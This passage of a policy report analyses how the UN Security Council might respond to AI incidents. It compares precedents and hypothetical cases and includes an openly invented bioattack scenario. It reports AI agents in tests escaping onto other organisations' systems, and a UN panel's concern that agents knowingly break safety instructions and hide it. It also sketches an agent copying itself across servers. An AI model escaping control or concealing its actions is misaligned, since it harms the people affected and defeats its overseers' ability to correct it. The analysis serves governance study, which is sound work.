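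#### France and the United Kingdom

Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. France argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This is probably a safer legal argument than the general claim that AI changes everything, since the Council already dealt with private access to biological and chemical weapons in resolution 1540. But France has also said that any Council role should complement other UN work.

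Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Britain supports international action, but his choice of the G20 suggests that it doesn't expect the Council to write the rules. A year earlier, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, had been even less specific, telling the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to a United Nations summary.

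China, France and the United Kingdom thus favour more international regulation in some form, but none of them asked the Council to impose it in these statements. Even if the United States and Russia did not object, it is unclear who would sponsor a binding resolution.

### Why the incidents led to a briefing and no resolution

American opposition is probably enough to explain why the Council adopted no resolution. The United States could have vetoed any draft. France had planned the meeting to draw attention to the risks. OpenAI is an American company, and Trump had just said that he did not want to rein in the industry. Binding rules on frontier AI would first affect American companies, so they would fail the low-cost condition that every adopted resolution in the earlier comparison met. Adopting them would also come close to accusing a permanent member of failing to supervise its industry.

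The incidents were also a weak basis for a threat determination. They caused limited known harm, and no government accused another of planning them. Hugging Face did not need the Council's help to end the attack. Albanese disclosed the Australian breach at a press conference, and Australia, a close American ally, had little reason to turn it into a diplomatic dispute.

The Council usually treats cyberattacks cautiously, even when governments accuse each other. Security Council Report examined letters in which states complained to the UN about cyberattacks and found that few explicitly invoked Article 39. States generally did not ask the Council to meet about particular incidents either. In March 2020 the Council discussed a large cyberattack on Georgia in a closed session, under "any other business". Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States then blamed Russian military intelligence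 in a statement to the press. Russia denied it, and the Council took no formal action.

The Council also had no text on cyberattacks that it could adapt. Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cybersecurity in 2021 but gave up after consulting the other members. Some disagreed about how international law applies to cyberspace, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with the General Assembly's work. Useful language existed elsewhere, including eleven voluntary norms for states, which the Assembly had endorsed, so a lack of wording is a weaker explanation than American opposition.

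Governments were paying attention to AI, so inattention does not explain the outcome. According to UN figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's September session mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But the Council's meeting came 72 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, during the week when world leaders were in New York anyway. No member seems to have thought the attack required an emergency meeting in July.

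Small arms show how slow the Council can be without a stronger shock. The Council first debated them as a separate subject in 1999 but did not adopt a general resolution on them until 2013. Meanwhile, it used arms embargoes and disarmament programmes in particular wars. It could deal with AI in the same piecemeal way, for example by asking peacekeepers to monitor AI-generated disinformation. But this would do little about an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in a peaceful country.

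Security Council Report has recommended an informal group of experts from Council members to follow technology, since one or two members could start it without a vote or consensus. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) also recommends adapting existing tools, because the permanent members do not agree on creating a formal AI body or even a new agenda item. It expresses hope that repeated debates will help form customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. That seems optimistic for frontier AI while the country with the leading companies openly rejects international control.

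### Brazil's warning and Morocco's suggestion

At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Brazil, then an elected member, said the Council should stay vigilant and be ready to respond to incidents involving AI. But it warned against "over-securitising" AI, or treating it too much as a security problem. AI also affects health, education and economic growth. If most of the discussion moves to the Council, its fifteen members will gain influence over those matters at the expense of other governments.

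Brazil's distinction between responding to an incident and writing general rules is similar to the one critics wanted when the Council debated resolution 1540. Egypt made the point more bluntly about cyberattacks in 2024, saying that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body". A sponsor of an AI resolution would probably face this objection, especially from developing countries that fear exclusion from the technology.

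Morocco was more willing to let the Council make rules. When the September 2025 debate resumed, it suggested that the Council consider addressing AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors with an approach like resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt certain laws and controls.

The suggestion has a political advantage, because no permanent member wants to defend terrorists. In the same debate, China urged the Council to prioritize addressing the misuse of AI by terrorist groups, extremists and criminal networks. A resolution limited to this danger would also place fewer demands on AI companies than general rules on how they build their models.

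But it would not obviously have covered the incidents of 2026, in which a legitimate company lost track of its own agents. The term "non-state actor" would also cause difficulty. In resolution 1540 it means anyone not acting under the lawful authority of a state, so if drafters copied the definition, it could include OpenAI and most other AI developers. They would have to decide whether to keep AI away from terrorists or to control the companies that make it. No government appears to have turned Morocco's suggestion into a draft.

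### The US-China channel and the General Assembly

The United States and China have made more progress on AI with each other than in the Council. Before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September 2026, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The day after the meeting, the United States announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

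This is the closest any government has come to the incident reporting that the Council's briefers requested. It is also evidence that the United States will make some agreements with China despite opposing global governance. But a channel between two governments gives no information to the other 191 UN members. Australia, for example, would have no right to hear about an agent that had entered its systems. Agreeing to exchange warnings also does not commit either government to accept international inspections or limits on its companies.

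Russia has used the General Assembly instead. In November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI, and more than 40 states abstained. The choice of forum fits Russia's argument that AI belongs in a body where every state has a vote. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so Russia could promote its ideas without accepting new duties or giving the Council a larger role.

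The Assembly had already created the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the Council's open debate on 24 November, Guterres asked governments to use both to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a multilateral framework with independent oversight, which the United States had rejected two months earlier. He was still urging governments to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, though he had told the Council in 2025 that it should be finished by 2026.

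## What kind of AI incident could win the permanent members' agreement?

A biological attack by terrorists who had used AI is the incident most likely to lead to a binding resolution. No permanent member would want to protect the attackers, and resolution 1540 already contains most of the wording the Council would need. Agreement would be much harder if a company lost control of its own system, because the developer would probably be American or Chinese and its government could veto the text. If a permanent member used AI to attack another country, the Council would almost certainly adopt nothing.

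These judgements are this report's own inferences from how the Council has voted on other shocks and what its members now say about AI. Governments and researchers have written far more about whether such incidents will happen than about how the Council would vote on them.

### How plausible are such incidents?

Loss of control has the best evidence, because it has already happened on a small scale. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a press release about the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach. In it, Bengio says that three conditions researchers had long warned about "came together in a real system, not a laboratory" that summer: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel blames neglect of basic cybersecurity,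 but it worries more that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find that uncertainty reassuring.

Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* notes that the guardrails in OpenAI's test, or the lack of them, were part of the test's design, so the breach is weaker evidence about products with their usual safeguards. But *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four similar cases that summer, in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

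Criminals and spies already use AI agents for hacking. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives two examples. In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking operation in which an AI agent had done most of the work by itself, and in 2025 and 2026 attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies. A cyberattack also disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but AI's role in it was unconfirmed when the essay appeared. None of these attacks cut off an essential service in several countries.

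The evidence on biological attacks comes more from tests and warnings. According to the LessWrong essay, the best AI systems have already shown that they can enable more people to develop dangerous pathogens. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that he would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they became widely possible, but that over a few years he saw "a serious risk of a major attack", perhaps with millions of casualties, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This is one well-informed executive's judgement, and he gave no probability.

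It can be hard to establish what AI contributed to a suspicious event. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes rules for deciding which AI incidents deserve an international response, and tests them on ten cases. One was a near miss with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In that case, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology.

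### Six incidents compared

The six conditions from the earlier comparison of shocks give a rough way to judge how the Council would react to an AI incident. The entries below assume a serious, recent incident and relations between the permanent members about as they were in late 2026.

| Incident | Culprit has no protector | Facts agreed | All five could be victims | Permanent member as sponsor | Wording ready | Low cost to the five | Likely result |
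|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-state group uses AI in a biological attack | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding duty |
| A group uses AI to disable infrastructure in several countries | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Appeal |
| Stolen model weights reach such a group | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Appeal, with a binding duty possible after months |
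| A company's system escapes control and harms several permanent members | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Appeal, or a narrow binding duty if the system is still running |
| A permanent member uses AI in an attack | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Nothing |
| A smaller state's AI programme causes alarm | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Nothing, or an appeal |

### A biological attack by a non-state group

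Suppose a group releases an engineered pathogen in a large city, and police find that its members had help from an AI model. The United States, the United Kingdom or France would probably draft the resolution, and if a permanent member had been attacked, it would almost certainly draft one itself. Many states outside the five would support it. At the Council's debate in November 2026, India called terrorist misuse of AI "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN* reports a similar Saudi warning. China had already asked the Council to give the subject priority.

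The permanent members would mainly dispute the facts. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and an outbreak might look natural for months. In that case the Council would probably treat it as a health emergency first and, judging by its record with COVID-19, respond slowly and weakly.

AI's role would be even harder to prove. The company that ran the model could search its records for the group's questions, but *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists reasons this might fail. The company may not have kept the conversations, or it may prefer to hide them. The attackers may have spread their work over several accounts and models. They may also have avoided monitored services, for instance by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

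The Council could avoid much of this by relying only on facts that everyone accepts. In 2013 it ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons without stating who had used them. After a biological attack, it could order states to tighten controls on pathogens and on companies that sell made-to-order DNA, but only urge action on AI, in a paragraph that begins with "calls upon". The binding duties would then mostly concern laboratories. A binding duty on AI developers would be more likely if police had seized the group's computers and could show other governments the model's answers to the group.

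A veto is still conceivable. If the group had used a Chinese open-weight model, the United States might insist on naming the model's origin, much as it once insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". China could object to a text that treated Chinese models as more dangerous than American ones. After an attack that killed thousands, both governments would be under heavy pressure to drop the dispute, although COVID-19 killed far more people and they still argued for three months.

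### An attack on infrastructure in several countries

All five permanent members depend on power grids, hospitals and banks that hackers can disable. Britain, France and the United States would probably sponsor a resolution. Russia would be the most likely to object, since it has argued that cyberattacks are too hard to trace for the Council to discuss them usefully.

Members would argue first about whether the attackers were a non-state group. Hackers sometimes work for a government, or with its tolerance. Anthropic blamed the 2025 operation on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. If American intelligence traced an attack to hackers in Russia or China, the government suspected of protecting them could veto a resolution.

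The attack would also be difficult to treat as an AI problem. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers it practically certain that attackers will use AI in the next attack on critical infrastructure, just as they use other software, and predicts that governments will respond by buying more AI for defence. Anthropic has itself argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defenders.

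The Council could start from the wording of resolution 2341 of 2017, which asked states to protect critical infrastructure from terrorist attacks, and from the voluntary norms on states' behaviour in cyberspace that the General Assembly has endorsed. But several permanent members run cyber operations and would resist any duty that might limit those operations. The likely result is therefore a condemnation and an appeal for cooperation.

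An AI incident that caused visible harm might win the permanent members' agreement. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to stop delivering fuel across the south-eastern United States. The hackers never touched the pipeline's controls, but the shutdown caused petrol queues and brought in the White House. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was more sophisticated, but it cut power to about 230,000 people for only a few hours and made little impression abroad. Neither attack led to a Council resolution. A binding one would probably require many deaths and a group that claimed responsibility.

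### Stolen model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that its training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. If a terrorist group obtained a frontier model's weights, the Council would face a danger much like the one behind resolution 1540, with a non-state group holding something dangerous that it has not yet used.

The United States would probably sponsor a resolution if the model was American. It would want other governments to search for copies, seize them and prosecute anyone who traded in them. A drafter could adapt the controls on dangerous materials in resolution 1540. Companies that already guard their models would spend fairly little to comply.

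The sponsor would first have to convince others that the group had a working copy. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so even the company might be unsure what had been taken. The harder dispute would be over which models the duty covered. Some developers, including several Chinese companies, publish their weights deliberately. Ordering states to guard one model would make little sense if another nearly as capable could be downloaded freely, but a duty that covered published models would hurt those companies.

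For this reason, China would probably oppose a broad duty, as would some companies and developing countries. Delangue told the Council in September that open-source tools help distribute capabilities that only a few companies or countries would otherwise hold, Xinhua reported. India raised the problem of technology denial in the same speech as its warning about terrorists. A sponsor could limit the text to stolen models above a certain capability level, but the Council has no agreed way to measure capability.

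Resolution 1540 took seven months without the pressure of a recent attack, even though relations among the five permanent members were better then than now. In this case, the Council would probably start with a non-binding appeal. It might impose a binding duty later if the group showed what it could do with the model.

### A company's system escapes control

An American company's AI agent might copy itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and disrupt payment systems in all five permanent members. The United States would then be both a victim and the government responsible for supervising the company. It could veto any draft resolution, and China would be in the same position if the developer were Chinese.

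Agreement would depend mostly on whether the host government could stop the system by itself. If it could, it would have little need for the Council and would send in its own investigators and perhaps change its own law. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government would watch AI "closely through the Department of Justice", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

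The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was an accident of this kind. *When have warning shots led to international …*, an essay in the newsletter The Option Space, describes the response. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Other governments studied the accident and changed their training and emergency plans, but they didn't negotiate a treaty, partly because the radiation had harmed nobody abroad.

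An escaped AI system that caused damage in several countries would provoke more anger. France or the United Kingdom might propose that governments license frontier AI, as Bengio urged the Council in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). China might support them if the developer was American. The United States would probably signal that it would veto a licensing requirement, and the sponsors would have to choose between forcing a public veto and accepting a weak text. The most likely compromise seems to be a statement of concern with an appeal to share information.

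If the host could not stop the system, it might want a resolution itself. American police have no authority over data centres in other countries, so the United States would need dozens of governments to find copies of the system, shut down the servers, block payments and preserve evidence. It turned to the Council in 2001 for much the same reason. The Council could order all states to take these steps against one identified system. The other permanent members would give up little, and even a government that rejects global rules for AI could support an emergency order that did not restrict its industry's normal business. Under these conditions, a binding resolution might pass within days.

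#### What the members would dispute

China and Russia could not search for copies of the system without knowing how to identify them, so the company would have to share technical details. Its government might fear giving rivals a valuable model or a working method of attack. Delangue suggested in September that companies should have to share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did at each step. Traces would help foreign governments check the company's story, but they can also show how a break-in worked. The United States would probably offer a summary, which others might not trust.

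Permanent members would have some reason for distrust, because the company involved would hold most of the evidence. It might blame foreign hackers, and a rival government might suspect that the "escape" was a failed intelligence operation. The UN's scientific panel might establish the basic facts without assigning blame, as UN investigators did in Syria in 2013. But the panel has no power to demand a company's records, and its brief on the Hugging Face breach came ten weeks after the attack ended.

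The threat determination might be easier. The panel's press release suggests that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security", a phrase a sponsor could quote. A European diplomat told Reuters before the September meeting that risks from loss of control fall "squarely" within the Council's mandate, according to The Straits Times. However, the Center on International Cooperation finds that what Article 39 means for AI remains underdeveloped. A government could still question the Council's authority on that basis, but its objection would sound weak while its own banks were closed.

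Liability would probably cause the most trouble. TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes* reports that Russia's ambassador said at a debate in November that technology had not changed the foundations of international security, including the responsibility of states. He was speaking generally, but a government could use the same principle to argue that the host should pay for the damage. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that Guterres asked technology companies at the same debate to recognise their potential legal responsibilities. The host would insist on removing any sentence that implied fault or compensation. Pakistan had a similar aim in 2004 when it got the word "henceforth" included in resolution 1540.

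#### The Chernobyl precedent

A permanent member has accepted binding rules after a disaster of its own. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, which then held the permanent seat that Russia holds now. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and it gave a full account only in late August. Yet within five months of the explosion, the Soviet Union and other governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance.

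The conventions dealt with future accidents, imposed the same duties on every party, and did not punish the Soviet Union for the accident that had just happened. An American or Chinese government might accept a duty to report dangerous AI incidents on similar terms, especially if its own law already required it to report them.

But governments negotiated the conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency rather than having the Council impose them. The agency had technical experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and the Soviet Union was already a member. AI has no equivalent body. Governments could also trace the fallout to a single reactor, while experts might argue for months about whether a company's model, a customer or a hacker had caused an AI disaster. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that a host country can accept rules after its own accident, but only weak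 evidence that it would accept them from the Security Council.

If the developer were Chinese, the United States would probably circulate a draft quickly and want to name the company. It would then have to consider how a general rule would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China would also have reasons to prefer neutral language. The two countries might well settle on the same text they would have accepted after an accident involving an American developer.

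### An attack by a permanent member

A permanent member that used AI in an attack would veto any resolution against it, as Russia did in February 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Its rivals would probably still propose one, partly to force a public veto.

Members would dispute whether an AI system or a human commander had chosen the targets. Guterres told the Council in November that when civilians die, the answer "must never be 'the algorithm did it'". But the permanent members do not want outside scrutiny of their military AI, and the Center on International Cooperation expects those developing it to resist regulation. Even *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* excludes military targeting from its scope, and discards a case about Israel's reported use of AI to identify targets.

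If the automated systems of two permanent members accidentally fired on each other and neither government wanted a war, they would probably negotiate directly. They might then ask the Council to endorse their agreement, as the United States and Russia did with their deal on Syrian chemical weapons.

### A smaller state's AI programme

An AI programme would be much harder to prove than North Korea's nuclear programme, the obvious precedent. North Korea announced its first nuclear test, and other countries could detect the explosion. A government can develop AI in ordinary data centres without any comparable signal. A resolution's sponsor, most likely the United States, would have to rely on intelligence that few others could check, and many governments remember that American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 were wrong.

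The accused state would also have broken no clear rule, since no treaty forbids building powerful AI. Developing countries would see sanctions on a programme that had harmed nobody as a dangerous precedent. China or Russia would probably protect a partner, and the United States would be reluctant to punish a country where American companies had built the data centres.

American companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI, so the United States can restrict a smaller state's programme without asking the Council. It might still want a resolution to stop other suppliers, but would probably get nothing or only a statement of concern. Sanctions like those of 2006 would become realistic if the state had used its system in an attack and its protector had lost patience.

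### Amodei's proposal of narrow agreements

The Council could also agree on measures before an incident, as Amodei proposed by video link on 23 September. He described two main risks, misuse and models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. He said both were serious enough for the Council and should not be left only to economic or technology ministries. He asked for verification systems, common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, Xinhua reported.

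The ban alone would change little in law. Whether or not AI is used, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons, and resolution 1540 covers non-state actors. The permanent members could therefore accept the ban while giving up almost nothing. It also fits existing US policy. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

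A useful ban would have to require specific steps from developers, such as testing a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens before releasing it. Amodei's other two suggestions deal with this, but the permanent members would have to give up more to accept them. Other states could verify an American model only if the United States or the company let them examine it. Miliband said Britain wanted a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*), but the United States opposes global rules.

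Even so, a narrow ban could save time later. On the first day of a crisis, the sponsor of a resolution could cite the ban's agreed wording on AI and biological weapons. Resolution 2397 served this purpose over North Korea in 2022, although it did not prevent the vetoes.

### What research on warning shots has found

People who work on AI policy often talk about a "warning shot", an event that makes extreme future risks obvious without being a global catastrophe itself. Many expect such an event to produce the rules that argument alone has not. The historical evidence only partly supports this expectation.

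*When have warning shots led to international …* compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It concludes that a shock is more likely to lead to an international agreement if a competent institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political interests align and a solution is ready. The essay calls this list a rough map rather than a predictive model, which is fair because it covers only a few well-known cases and the conditions overlap.

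The ozone case is most relevant to the companies' role. Scientists suggested in 1974 that common industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and the industry lobbied against regulation for ten years. Scientists found the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives and supported a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for international standards too, but a rule that slowed frontier AI would restrict both companies' main product, whereas DuPont could sell a safer product in place of the old one.

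In other cases, severity alone was not enough to produce a fast, binding agreement. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. In response to COVID-19, they negotiated for more than three years before adopting a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is more pessimistic. Its tests include whether an event would be sudden, whether the public would blame AI for it, and whether people would then want less AI. It finds that the public would often not blame AI for a pandemic, and that pandemics, cyberattacks and new weapons may all persuade governments to invest in more AI. It concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. However, the essay supports an immediate halt to the development of more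 capable general AI, so its standard for an adequate response is far higher than a Council resolution. An attack that led only to controls on pathogens would not meet that standard but might still produce a binding resolution.

An incident may also lack a clear beginning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control predicts that it will develop "gradually, and then suddenly", without a dramatic blackout at the start. In the cases compared earlier, the sponsors could usually point to a particular attack, test or emergency declaration. In a series of small failures, sponsors would have no obvious day to call a vote.

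Others think smaller events can add up. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay by a campaigner with more than 15 years in the field, argues that the world does not need a catastrophe, because incidents like the Hugging Face breach and public statements by experts can draw enough attention. The breach did help bring company heads before the Council, which supports the point about attention, but it did not lead to a draft resolution. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to waiting for disasters at all, since the work is meant to prevent them, and denies that support would easily follow a disaster.

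### Might no incident be enough?

A sceptic can argue that none of the likely incidents would win the permanent members' agreement, and for the same reasons. One reason is that governments would not agree on what had happened. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that can be attributed to them. An AI incident may involve a company, a customer, a stolen account and a model whose behaviour nobody fully understands, so each permanent member could choose the explanation that suited it.

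The commercial stakes are also larger than in any of the earlier cases. Trump said in September that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot" and would keep its lead. Kratsios had told the Council a year earlier that his government would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He took the same position after the Hugging Face breach, so the most serious loss of control so far had not changed the position of the government whose agreement would matter most.

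Finally, the United States and China could deal with each other directly. Their incident channel lets them exchange warnings without giving Russia a veto or 191 other governments a say. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow likewise started with a hotline between themselves, and the main multilateral treaty on nuclear weapons followed only in 1968. If a two-country arrangement gives both leading AI powers most of what they need, neither has much reason to put political effort into the Council.

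This argument is strong in ordinary times, but permanent members have changed their behaviour quickly when they were the victims. After the 2001 attacks, the United States asked the Council to impose the core of a convention that the United States itself had not ratified. Russia sought new resolutions on terrorism in 1999 and 2004 after attacks at home. A government that opposes global AI rules today might sponsor some within weeks if terrorists used AI to kill thousands of its citizens. A channel with China would not be enough in that case, because the attackers could operate from any country.

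A shock to a permanent member does not always produce a new resolution. Russia did not get one after the 2024 concert hall attack. In 1999, 2001 and 2004, the affected permanent member was also asking other governments to act against an outside enemy. By contrast, after an accident at an American AI company, the United States would be asking the Council to bind an American industry, and Congress could write those rules without giving China and Russia a vote.

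## What would a fast AI resolution say, and what would it lack?

The Council would be most likely to agree on binding duties after a biological attack in which terrorists used AI. Even then, its first resolution would probably contain little about AI, and most of its orders would concern pathogens, laboratories and the attackers. Duties on AI would come later, if at all, and the drafters would have much less wording they could copy than the drafters in 2001 did.

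### An illustration: six months after a biological attack

The example below is an illustration with invented events and wording. Its timing comes from the earlier cases.

Suppose that on day 0 the French government confirms that an outbreak in Paris began with the deliberate release of an engineered virus, and a small group with no ties to any state claims responsibility. On day 9 police find the group's laboratory and seize its computers. The files show that the group had help from an American company's chatbot, which it used through several accounts, and a Chinese open-weight model, which it had downloaded and stripped of its safeguards.

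| Period | Likely text | Legal force | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 and 2 | Condemnation and a call for cooperation | No new duties | Resolution 1368, one day after the attacks |
| First month | Orders on suspects, pathogens and DNA, with an appeal on AI | Binding, except on AI | Resolution 1373, 17 days after the attacks |
| First half-year | A general duty to prevent terrorist use of AI, and a committee | Binding but vague | Resolution 1540, 84 days after Khan's confession and 218 after Bush's call |

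On day 1 the Council condemns the attack and asks all states to help find the people responsible. Nobody mentions AI, because the police have not found the computers yet. If the members remember how resolution 1530 wrongly blamed ETA for the Madrid bombings, they name no culprit, even though a group has claimed the attack. The Council can easily determine that the attack is a threat to the peace, because it has treated all international terrorism as one since 2001. It doesn't need to decide whether AI can be such a threat, which saves time but leaves the sponsor of a later AI resolution with no finding to cite.

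By about day 20, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have a draft with five main paragraphs:

- The Council *decides* that all states shall find the attackers and their helpers and bring them to justice.
- It *decides* that all states shall secure dangerous pathogens and record who holds them.
- It *decides* that all states shall require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their customers and orders.
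- It *calls upon* states to encourage AI developers to test their models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and to share information about misuse.
- It *requests* the Secretary-General to report within 90 days on the part AI played, with advice from the UN's scientific panel.

The first two orders mostly repeat resolutions 1373 and 1540, so foreign ministries can approve them in days. The third goes further, but officials can understand it quickly because it concerns a physical product. The AI paragraph remains an appeal because investigators are still reading the seized files, and neither the United States nor China wants to bind its companies before it knows what the files contain. The two governments also argue over whether to name the models' origins, but each has a company to protect in this example, so they settle on "AI systems" within a week.

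Any duties on AI would have to come from a second resolution. Around day 110 the Secretary-General reports, and the permanent members spend two months negotiating over his findings. The Council then decides that all states shall take "appropriate effective" measures to prevent non-state actors from using AI to make biological weapons. It creates a committee for two years and gives states six months to report. Developing countries get a sentence that protects peaceful uses of AI.

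This second resolution is much less certain than the first. Rostow thought that a delay of a few weeks might have prevented resolution 1373, and by day 170 the Paris outbreak may be over. Without another attack or striking evidence from the computers, the Council might adopt only a further appeal. The timetable also assumes that everyone knows from the start that the outbreak was deliberate. If doctors first took it for a natural disease, every step would come later.

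### Resolution 1540's duties, rewritten for AI

If a government took up Morocco's suggestion of an approach like resolution 1540, the three core duties might become, in plain words:

1. States must not help non-state actors to obtain or use dangerous AI capabilities.
2. States must make it a crime for non-state actors to obtain, develop or use these capabilities, or to help or pay someone else to do so.
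3. States must keep track of the models on their territory that have these capabilities, make sure that the holders protect them, and control transfers abroad.

All of this depends on knowing which capabilities are dangerous, and governments have no agreed list. The Council did not list controlled items in 2004 either, but everybody knew what a nuclear weapon was, and groups of supplier countries had published lists of parts and materials. AI capabilities are harder to list because evaluators have to infer them from tests. A model may refuse a question but answer a reworded version, and it may do much better when connected to other software. Its answers about viruses may also help a vaccine researcher as much as a terrorist. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, describes the absence of "red lines" as the main gap in the field, particularly for AI that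 people could not control or contain.

The ban on support would be hard to apply because support for dangerous AI looks much like support for AI in general. No private group has a legitimate use for a nuclear bomb, so a government that helps one build a bomb is plainly in breach. But governments give AI companies grants, cheap electricity and public data, and under the 2004 definition most of those companies would count as non-state actors. Read literally, the ban could therefore prohibit ordinary industrial policy. Drafters could limit it to support for people who intend to cause mass casualties, but then it would add very little to resolutions 1373 and 1540. They would also have to decide whether a government is supporting terrorists when it funds a company that publishes its model weights.

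The duty to pass criminal laws has a similar problem. Resolution 1540 already covers using AI to make a biological weapon, and a law against having a dangerous model could catch universities, hospitals and hobbyists who legally downloaded one the year before. Police would also struggle to detect the offence, because a person who runs a downloaded model at home needs no supplier and leaves no record of their questions with the developer.

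The duty to control models fails most clearly when applied to weights. When German and Italian authorities stopped the *BBC China*, they kept centrifuge parts from Libya by taking them off the ship. Weights cross borders as data, so customs officers have no container to open. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by checking stocks against records, but a company whose weights have leaked still has all of them, so a similar check would not reveal the leak. Once a developer has published its weights, no government can recall the copies.

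Private ownership adds another difficulty, because the Council binds states but companies hold the frontier models and employ many of the people who understand them. A government would need a law that lets officials examine a company's security and test its models, and officials able to do both. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, as it had reached the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Governments took decades to build the inspectorates for those industries. Most states have no such inspectorate for AI and no frontier developer to inspect, so well over a hundred governments might end up reporting on an industry in a handful of countries.

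Some parts of resolution 1540 would transfer better. Customs officers can examine pathogens, laboratory equipment and advanced chips, and a state can require companies to guard unpublished model weights. A government could start without a new Council vote. The resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists if it could be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a government that put certain AI models on its list would arguably already have a duty to control them. But each government writes its own list, and the effort would achieve little unless the United States and China listed the same models.

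### What else would be missing?

Drafters would need a threshold to define which AI systems the resolution covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Drafters could easily copy that number, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. A small model trained on virology data might be more useful to terrorists than a much larger general one. A threshold based on tests would be more accurate, but governments would have to agree on the tests, and that work is at an early stage. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper on how to harmonise existing safety thresholds. With a vote only days away, the drafters would probably write "advanced AI systems" and leave each government to define the term, as drafters did with "terrorism" in 2001.

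Independent verification would probably be missing too, since neither resolution 1373 nor resolution 1540 gives anyone a right to inspect. The gap would be larger for AI, because an inspector can learn something about a laboratory from its locks and freezers but has to test a model at length to find out what it can do. The company might also show the inspector a safer version than the one it uses internally. The United States and China would each suspect the other's experts of collecting secrets.

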